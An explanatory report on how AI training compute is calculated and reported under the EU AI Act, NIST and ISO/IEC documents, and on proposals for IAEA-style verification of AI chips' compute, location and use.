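# Standards for Reporting AI Training Compute and IAEA-Style Verification of AI Chips

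## Why governments want to measure AI training and check the chips

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model, under a stated rule about which operations count. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and the United States restricts exports of the chips that do the arithmetic. In both cases, officials depend heavily on what companies tell them, so researchers have looked for ways to check the figures and the hardware independently. Many of them model their approach on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies what states declare about their nuclear material.

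### Training runs, chips and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a certain structure. During a training run, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model's outputs improve. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes this second stage as the one that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Running the finished model for its users is called inference.

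AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The same chips can run both training and inference. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts, and Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

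A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s measures how many such operations a chip can do in a second. The two are easy to confuse, but a law about one differs from a law about the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's older A100 chip, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching that threshold would take about 53,000 A100s running for a week, or 5,300 running for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

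The compute used to train AI models has grown enormously. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimated that training took 7 × 10⁵ FLOP for the Perceptron in 1958 and up to 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Yet the article found that none of the prize-winning papers at three leading AI conferences in 2021 stated its compute unambiguously. It argued for reporting compute partly on scientific grounds, since nobody can reproduce an experiment without knowing its size, and partly on regulatory grounds.

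### Why regulators count operations

Regulators would like to know about a powerful model before anyone uses it, and if possible before the developer finishes it. Tests of what the model can do come late for that purpose, but developers can estimate its total training compute before the run begins, because they have to plan ahead to book tens of thousands of chips for months.

A training compute figure is useful only if it relates to what the model can do. The argument that it does rests on scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction errors (its "loss") fall as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and a more able model can do more damage if it is misused or fails. Heim and Koessler call this connection the most important feature of training compute, and perhaps the most controversial.

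Their other arguments are practical. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold, while using the same methods, gets a worse model. Compute is also expensive (on their assumptions, about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶), so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says that compute appears in AI law mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

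Heim and Koessler want training compute to serve only as an "initial filter" for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine what precautions each one needs. Other fields of law use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although the number of users is a poor measure of harm.

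### What loosens the link

The most familiar objection is that better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The rate is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly reduction that range, including their error bars, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

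Even the lower end of that range matters for a fixed threshold. If efficiency doubles each year, matching a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would take a quarter as much compute in two years. A tenfold yearly improvement would cut the requirement to a hundredth, and a fiftyfold one would cut it to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which about twenty A100s could supply in a week. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that if this progress continues unabated, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible eventually.

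Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, which works in the threshold's favour. In one set of experiments that the Epoch AI article discusses, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds generally, a group with few chips gains less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, millions of times below the EU's threshold, so they provide only limited grounds for doubting the fast estimates.

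Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to decide which compute to count. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from stages after pretraining. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because later stages usually added only about 1% to total compute. That advice is now outdated because it excludes reinforcement learning, which can greatly change what a model can do.

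Pretraining still matters, though. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

A count of training compute leaves out compute spent at inference. A developer can make a finished model more capable without changing its training total by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes uses as much compute as a small training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, could also keep capable models below the thresholds.

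One alternative to measuring compute is perplexity, which is pretraining loss in another form. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use it to compare their models. Perplexity would reflect gains from better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. Kaplan objects that it would miss reinforcement learning, and Mowshowitz adds that scores depend on the test data and on how each model splits text into pieces, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. Measuring perplexity also requires a trained model, whereas a regulator can estimate compute from the number of chips and the number of days they run.

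The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is harsher and considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the threshold is used for. If developers who exceed it only have to send a notification and run some tests, a crude indicator is enough, provided that someone revises it from time to time. Barnett proposes an international agreement that forbids training above the threshold. An error in that threshold could allow the kind of model the agreement is meant to prevent, so his plan also restricts research into more efficient methods.

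### Who writes the rules and who inspects

A number with legal consequences needs an agreed way to calculate it and someone to check the result. The relevant organisations do quite different jobs.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes guidance on technology that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards, which national standards bodies negotiate and approve by consensus. Their joint subcommittee for AI is called SC 42. In the strict sense, a standard is a document like those from ISO and IEC, agreed by consensus and backed by a recognised standards body. NIST guidelines and laws are not standards in this sense, although laws often refer to standards.

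Unlike these bodies, the IAEA sends inspectors to check whether declarations are true. Under agreements with states, the inspectors compare what a government has declared about its nuclear material with what they find on site. The agency has no authority over AI chips, and people who speak of "IAEA-style" verification generally mean its methods or a new, similar institution.

### Three questions about one data centre

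Verifying AI compute involves three questions that need to be kept separate: how much compute a developer used, where the chips are, and what the chips are computing. Proposals often confuse them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, lists computing capacity, location and use as separate things that one might verify.

Suppose a developer owns a data centre with 20,000 A100 chips. It declares that it trained one model there this year, using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under the EU's threshold. Inspectors visit and find all 20,000 chips in their racks. From that count, they can calculate that the chips could perform at most about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at rated speed, which is 25 times the declared figure. The declared run would have taken about two weeks at that speed, and the inspectors can't tell from their visit what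 the chips did for the rest of the year.

Even if the regulator confirmed the figure of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would not know whether the owner still had all the chips. The owner could have shipped 2,000 of them to a forbidden buyer before the run and still reached the same total by running the remaining 18,000 for less than two days longer.

Evidence that chips are running a chatbot for customers this week does not show how much compute went into training it. The developer may have done part of the training last year in another country. If the evidence arrives over the internet with nothing to tie it to a place, it also does not show where the chips are.

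Different authorities care about different parts of this. The EU's rules for large models depend on the total compute used in training. US export officials worry, with some reason, about where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's computing power. An agreement like Barnett's would require information on all three parts.

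### From prototype to routine use

Many proposals for getting such answers remotely rely on attestation, a signed statement from a device about its identity and software. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, so the verifier (the party that receives the evidence and decides whether a declaration holds) can check the statement without taking the owner's word for it.

Announcements in this field often leave unclear whether a technique is a prototype, in a pilot, or deployed. A prototype is a technique that only its makers have tested. In a pilot, a real operator tries the technique for a limited time and an outside verifier judges the evidence. A deployed technique is in routine use. A technique that works well as a prototype can still fail as a pilot, for instance because the operator will not let an outsider near the machines.

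As of December 2026, training compute totals are still largely declared by developers themselves, and neither NIST nor ISO/IEC appears to have published a standard for reporting them. Checks on chips' location have progressed furthest. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software against smuggling. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is a small share of the roughly 20 million in the world, and Nvidia is checking chips that it sold itself. Techniques for checking what chips compute are mostly prototypes, and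 no international body appears to have run an attestation pilot. Experts disagree on whether rival states could ever rely on checks inside the hardware, and the estimates gathered by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

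## How training compute is calculated

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its design or from the chips that trained it. The architecture method counts the arithmetic the design requires for each piece of training data. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement of the AI Act (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, web page).

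### Where the six comes from

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token. The chip multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer of the model and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

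During training, the chip then works backwards through the model to find out how to reduce its error. For each parameter it calculates how much that parameter contributed to the error, and also how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. Each calculation again takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs about 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and for D tokens of training data:

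C = 6ND

Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study that outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study shares a main title and one author with Heim and Koessler's paper. It adds that a "frozen" parameter, which the developer keeps fixed during training, requires four operations instead of six, since the chip can skip calculating how to change it. The total also depends on the unit, since some researchers count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves the result.

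The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of compute, mainly from attention, the part of a transformer (the usual design for language models) that relates each token to the others in the same text. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues checked how much this matters for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

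They would want a more detailed formula if developers began to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The Commission tries to deal with this by limiting the formula to models whose parameter count is well above one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. That condition excludes almost no models, because one-twelfth of a million-token input is about 83,000, and even small language models have hundreds of millions of parameters.

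### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method needs four numbers:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

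Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the architecture method, the run uses 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer has 8,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers), and reaches 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, the run lasts 2.8 million seconds, or about 33 days. Multiplying the chips' combined speed by the length of the run gives the same total as the architecture method.

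Utilisation is the number most open to argument. The Commission's guidelines include an estimate for an unnamed image generator with a billion parameters, whose developer reported 200,000 hours of use on A100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission got about 10²³ FLOP, which is also its rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose. The same chip-hours would give 4.3 × 10²² FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.3 × 10²³ at 60%.

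Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that regulators can compare them. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The researchers would use their geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the official figure.

But the comparison is only informative if utilisation is measured independently of the 6ND estimate. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by 6N and dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. When that figure is used in the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6ND again. Developers can avoid this circularity by measuring the chips' activity directly, although according to *Please Report Your Compute* the software for this sometimes overcounts or undercounts.

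Erben and colleagues mainly favour the hardware method for regulators. It works for any training technique and lets a company keep its model's design and dataset size secret. However, it can't distinguish between techniques run on the same chips or count work done on another company's machines. The architecture method can distinguish between techniques, and a developer can apply it before training starts without forecasting utilisation.

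### The extra forward pass

Direct measurement of chip activity also counts calculations that are repeated to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them for a large model takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recompute them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N operations per token, so the formula becomes 8ND. The example run would then take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and about 43 days at the same speed.

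Counting every operation the chips performed would put this model over the EU's threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total stays at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP because developers may leave out recomputation that only saves memory. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium concerned with AI safety, recommends the same on the grounds that repeating a calculation doesn't make the model more capable. That is a good reason, since training would produce the same model with or without the recomputation.

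However, averaging could still count the repeated work. If the developer's hardware estimate included that work, the geometric mean that Erben and colleagues propose would be 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly over the threshold. Anyone checking a declaration against chip measurements therefore needs to know how the developer managed memory.

### How much error is acceptable

The Commission expects an estimate to be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends. They should also document their method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

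A developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could thus have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin. Actual compute could also exceed 10²⁵ for any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and the Commission's annex on compute contains no rule for deciding such cases.

*Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft that the Commission's AI Office circulated that April, contained a 5% allowance instead. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends 5%. Both allowances cover only deliberate shortcuts, such as ignoring minor steps in the calculation, whereas the 30% margin covers error from any source.

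Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They argue that compute thresholds are meant to separate models that differ tenfold in compute, so it hardly matters if a developer reports a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 4 × 10²⁵. This is reasonable for a model well above the threshold, but for the example model, a few percentage points could decide whether the developer has to notify the Commission.

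### Which work counts as training

Both formulas calculate the compute used for a given piece of work, but reporting a total also requires a rule for which pieces to include. As a general rule, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities toward the 10²⁵ threshold. For models that don't pose systemic risk, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so the same run can have two correct totals.

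Erben and colleagues count a computation as training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The Frontier Model Forum gives a short list of principles but no general test.

| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number precision | All operations count equally | Count the operations actually performed | All operations count equally, including integer ones |
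| Sparse models | Multiply passes by operations per pass | Count only active parameters | No specific rule |
| Synthetic data | Count its generation unless the data is public | Leave it out if other models could use it | No rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Falls under the general rule | Count it, including the model's own attempts | No rule |
| Auxiliary and teacher models | Leave out their training | Usually count only their use | Treat models never trained together as separate |
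| Failed runs | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Fine-tuning before release | Count | Count | Report only the best variant |

How to account for precision and sparse models is mostly a technical question, with right and wrong answers once a regulator has decided to count useful arithmetic. The other items depend more on what lawmakers want the threshold to cover, and each can change whether a developer is above or below it.

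### Precision and sparse models

Chips can work with numbers of different precision. An H100 that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers does about twice as many operations a second, so at the same utilisation the example run would take about half the time but use the same total number of operations. Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, seems reasonable because Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers does only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations on 16-bit numbers.

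A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers but puts the 16-bit peak speed into the hardware formula will report half the true compute. *Please Report Your Compute* recommends stating the number format for this reason. When a chip runs two jobs in different formats at once, its utilisation reading doesn't separate them. Erben and colleagues suggest using the higher peak speed in this case, though this risks overcounting.

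How to count operations at very low precision is less settled. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with simple operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula might fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce the example to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. However, they get 0.16 by comparing how much energy the operations use, which doesn't measure how many are performed. Under the Frontier Model Forum's rule, which includes integer operations, most of that reduction would disappear.

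In a sparse model, most commonly a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some sections of the network. The formula therefore matches the arithmetic the chips perform only if it counts the active parameters, meaning those used for each token. If the example model had a trillion parameters in total but used 100 billion for each token, the formula would give 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters and 9 × 10²⁵ with all of them.

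The formula in the Commission's April draft used the number of active parameters, but the final guidelines use the total number. This could overstate a sparse model's compute tenfold, but the Commission now offers the formula only for "some dense" models. Developers of sparse models have to use its more general method, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of operations in each pass.

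### Text that models write

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, includes the computation used to generate it in training compute. Generating each token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters in the generating model.

Suppose that one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example are synthetic. The developer generated them using another model with 100 billion parameters and kept one draft in ten, so it generated ten trillion tokens in total, which took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission counts the rejected drafts because the developer needed them to find the good ones. This raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model being trained over the threshold.

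Under the rules Erben and colleagues propose, the total stays at 9 × 10²⁴, because other developers could train on the same text. They acknowledge that the recital supports the opposite conclusion. They also doubt that anyone could audit a dataset to work out which parts a model had written.

The Commission has a similar worry about public data, so it exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public text. Read literally, this would let the developer in the example get back under the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model. The April draft instead let developers make a reasonable estimate of missing information when they had bought the data or used someone else's model.

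### Learning from attempts

During reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts at a task can take far more compute than training on them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the parameter updates would omit more than 99% of the compute.

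They include the self-play because its value depended on how the system was playing at the time. The same positions would have been much less useful for training a different model. By that reasoning, the attempts that a language model makes during its own reinforcement learning count too. They also fall under the Commission's general rule, because they are meant to improve the model's capabilities.

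Erben and colleagues' 20% allowance fits poorly with this. They estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and leaving out stages of that size does little harm. But they also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's compute after pretraining, mainly to improve the model's reasoning. If the developer in the example added a reinforcement learning stage of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that stage would make up 18% of the new total. The developer could leave it out of detailed tracking, even though it takes the model over 10²⁵ FLOP.

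### Teachers, helpers and merged models

Developers often use other models to train a model. A reward model scores the main model's answers, and distillation uses a larger "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". The Commission does not count the compute used to train these other models. A developer could therefore use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its student, and the student could stay below the threshold if generating the teacher's outputs took little compute.

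Counting all of the teacher's training compute would create the opposite problem, because every student's total would include the teacher's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however small and weak the student was. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to measure how much a helper's compute contributes to the main model's abilities. They count the compute used to run a helper when its output is specific to the model in training. If the two models improve each other during training, Erben and colleagues also count the compute used to train the helper.

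Later training stages can use very little compute. In AllenAI's Tülu 405B, one stage taught the model to prefer better answers by comparing pairs of responses. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. It raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues warn that such small stages can still improve particular abilities that matter for risk, so they would let a regulator demand figures for them.

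There is sharper disagreement over how to count compute when a developer combines finished models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, because they expect the combination to draw on existing abilities more than create new ones. They concede that a company could exploit this to hide compute. The Commission counts the compute behind all the weights in the new model, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum would do the same, but only if the developer then trains the combined model further.

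### Failed runs and later updates

All three leave out experiments and abandoned runs. The Commission excludes this compute because it helps the final model only through what people learn from it, but includes the compute from an abandoned run if the developer reuses its weights to start a new one. These exclusions make models easier to compare, but the total is a poor measure of how much compute a company used for research. A developer who needed ten attempts reports the same total as one who succeeded on the first. *Please Report Your Compute* also recommends reporting the final run, though it describes a total that includes earlier experiments as more rigorous.

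Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller set of examples. Its compute counts toward the total when the developer does it before release. But companies now update their models repeatedly, and it is less clear when an updated model becomes a new one. Three later updates of 5 × 10²³ FLOP each would bring the example model's total to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The April draft would generally have treated a developer's updates as versions of the same model unless they used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold (roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for systemic risk). The final guidelines also set a compute threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Frontier Model Forum's lighter approach, developers with several variants of one model above a threshold would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

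### Revisions since July 2025

The European Commission has said it will review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as technology and experience require. In May 2026, the official download page still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from late July, describes the 10²³ test as current, although it gives 2026 dates for the guidelines that conflict with the Commission's own.

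Erben and colleagues recommend raising the 10²⁵ threshold to 10²⁶, because it catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Every version of the example run above would then fall below the threshold, and the same arguments about counting would affect a smaller group of developers with much larger runs. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission had not committed to a change.

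## What NIST, ISO/IEC and the law ask developers to report

A standard could make disputes over synthetic data and repeated calculations matter less by having every developer treat them the same way when counting training compute. Neither NIST nor ISO/IEC appears to have published such a standard. The closest documents are a draft template for describing AI models and a few technical texts on chips and training efficiency. Lawmakers have gone further, though mostly by setting compute thresholds. Of the main EU and US laws with a threshold, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to tell a government how much compute they used.

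### NIST's template for describing a model

A zero draft is a first text that NIST writes with public input and hands to a standards committee as a starting point. NIST launched a pilot project for zero drafts in March 2025. The people it consulted wanted AI standards quickly, but also wanted a wider range of experts to help write them, which tends to slow the work down. NIST offered four topics, none of which was training compute. It chose two for the pilot, testing and the documentation of datasets and models. It left terminology for AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content for later.

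A compute figure would fit most naturally in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets*, an outline from September 2025. Its template had eight fields for describing a model, from its name and intended use to its training, evaluation and governance. For the training field, it suggested describing the datasets, their limitations and the training protocol. An appendix divided each field into smaller ones, but neither it nor the template had a field for compute. NIST deliberately kept the template general, including only what the research literature and its contributors clearly supported, and left most of the detail to a possible second standard.

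The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026 and still has no field for training compute. Its basic model template requires only the field that identifies the model. It recommends the governance field and makes the other six, including training, optional. A more detailed version, called the default profile, upgrades training to "recommended", but the subfield on how the developer carried out the training remains optional. A developer could state its compute there or add a field of its own, but would still conform if it never mentioned compute.

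This omission makes some sense because the template is meant mainly to help outsiders decide whether a model suits their purposes and then build on it. A company choosing a translation model has little use for a count of operations. The template also covers only public documentation. Amironesei and Dunietz expect regulators to receive more detail than the public, and they advise developers to leave out proprietary information. A developer that regards its compute as a trade secret could cite that advice.

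The draft also does not provide for an outside check. It recommends a field on the steps the developer took to make sure the documentation is accurate. This field may record who reviewed the documentation and when, but the reviewer can be an employee.

### Working out compute from the other fields

The template has places for both inputs to the 6ND formula. The model description may include the number of parameters, and an optional dataset field gives the size of the training data, for instance in tokens. Estimating training compute from these two numbers could give a badly wrong answer.

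The draft has no field for the number of passes through the data and doesn't distinguish active parameters from total ones, so a reader could misestimate training compute. The 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example processed 15 trillion tokens and used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If those tokens came from three passes through a five-trillion-token dataset, a reader who used the dataset's size would get 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the true figure. If the model was also sparse, with a trillion parameters in total and 100 billion active, the reader might use the total and get 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's threshold lies between these two estimates.

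The fields on synthetic data have a similar gap. The default profile recommends that developers describe how they generated any synthetic data in a dataset and what share of the dataset it makes up. In the worked example, the developer kept one draft in ten, so 90% of the compute used to generate text went into drafts left out of the dataset.

The draft offers a fairly easy way to fix all this, because it lets any interested party write a "profile" that adapts the template to a particular use. A profile can add fields, require them under certain conditions and specify how to fill them in, as long as it doesn't contradict the basic template. Amironesei and Dunietz give the example of privacy policies, which a profile for medical datasets would probably require and one for astronomical images would not. Someone could write a profile for frontier models that set out counting rules and required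 developers to report training compute above, say, 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers who claim to follow the standard must say whether they mean the basic template or a particular profile, so a customer or regulator could insist on the profile that includes compute. No such profile appears to exist yet.

### From NIST to an international standard

NIST accepted comments on the July draft until 16 September 2026 and described the next version as "possibly final". It will then submit the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the text as a new project and SC 42 accepts the proposal, national standards bodies will negotiate it through the usual process. NIST expects to contribute heavily but will be "just one voice among many", and it does not plan to maintain the document itself.

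As of early December 2026, no later version or submission to INCITS/AI seems to be public. ISO usually allows 18 months to three years for a project, so an international standard based on this draft is unlikely before 2028. It could differ considerably from the draft, since other countries could ask for a compute field during the negotiation or remove one that the United States had added.

The finished standard would be voluntary too, unless a law made it binding. The draft uses "shall" for its requirements, but a developer must meet them only if it wants to claim conformity.

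The second zero draft, on testing, is further behind. NIST released an outline in 2025 and took comments on it until 12 September that year (NIST, 2025). By the end of July 2026, there was still only the outline. The planned document is a general framework for how an organisation should approach testing, not a guide to particular methods. NIST has since published what appears to be a separate draft on evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with comments open until 6 October. Both projects concern how to assess AI systems, so neither is an obvious place for rules on reporting compute.

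### The closest ISO/IEC documents

SC 42 has published dozens of documents on AI. Three come close to this topic, but none is a full International Standard. One is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or agreement is incomplete. The other two are technical reports, which provide information and contain no requirements.

ISO/IEC TS 42112, *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization*, is a 17-page technical specification published in June 2026. It is for companies that supply computing platforms and companies that train models on them. Efficiency here means shorter training time and either less hardware or better use of it. The advice covers preparing data, splitting work across many chips, detecting faults and saving the model at intervals.

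TS 42112 is about using less compute for a given result, and it provides no way to state how much compute a developer used. Its definitions section covers nine terms, such as "fault" and "grid search", but not training compute or FLOP. Its table of contents lists no section on counting or reporting operations.

Some of what the specification covers would still matter for a reporting standard. When chips fail during a long run, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model, and the chips have to repeat any training done since that copy. If the 33-day run in the worked example had 20 failures, each losing three hours of work, the repeated training would add nearly 8% to the chips' total. ISO/IEC recommend saving copies periodically to limit such losses, but the specification deals with the lost time. A reporting standard would have to specify whether the lost work counts toward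 the reported compute.

The older of the technical reports, ISO/IEC's *Overview of machine learning computing devices* (TR 17903, 2024), surveys the terminology and features of AI chips. It notes that in International Standards "a definition of computing does not exist", so it pieces one together from narrower terms such as cloud computing and quantum computing. It then defines machine learning computing as processing that uses infrastructure "to train and execute ML models". This definition is of little use for setting a training compute threshold, because it puts training and inference in the same category and a threshold depends on separating them.

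In the report, ISO/IEC also caution against relying on FLOP/s, a chip's speed in operations per second, because it does not reliably show how well the chip will do on a real task. A count of images or sentences processed per second can be a better guide. That is good advice for choosing among chips, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the number of sentences per second depends on the model as well as the chip, and a legal threshold needs a unit that is the same for every model.

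TR 17903 notes that no International Standard specifies a common set of the mathematical functions that AI chips perform. Each manufacturer defines its own, and similar functions can differ in what they do. Software that counts operations might therefore produce different counts on different companies' chips.

Precision can also affect the count. When a chip can't handle numbers of a certain length, its software may split each number into parts, process them one at a time and combine the results. One multiplication in the model's design then becomes several on the chip. The architecture method would count one multiplication, while a hardware counter might record all of them.

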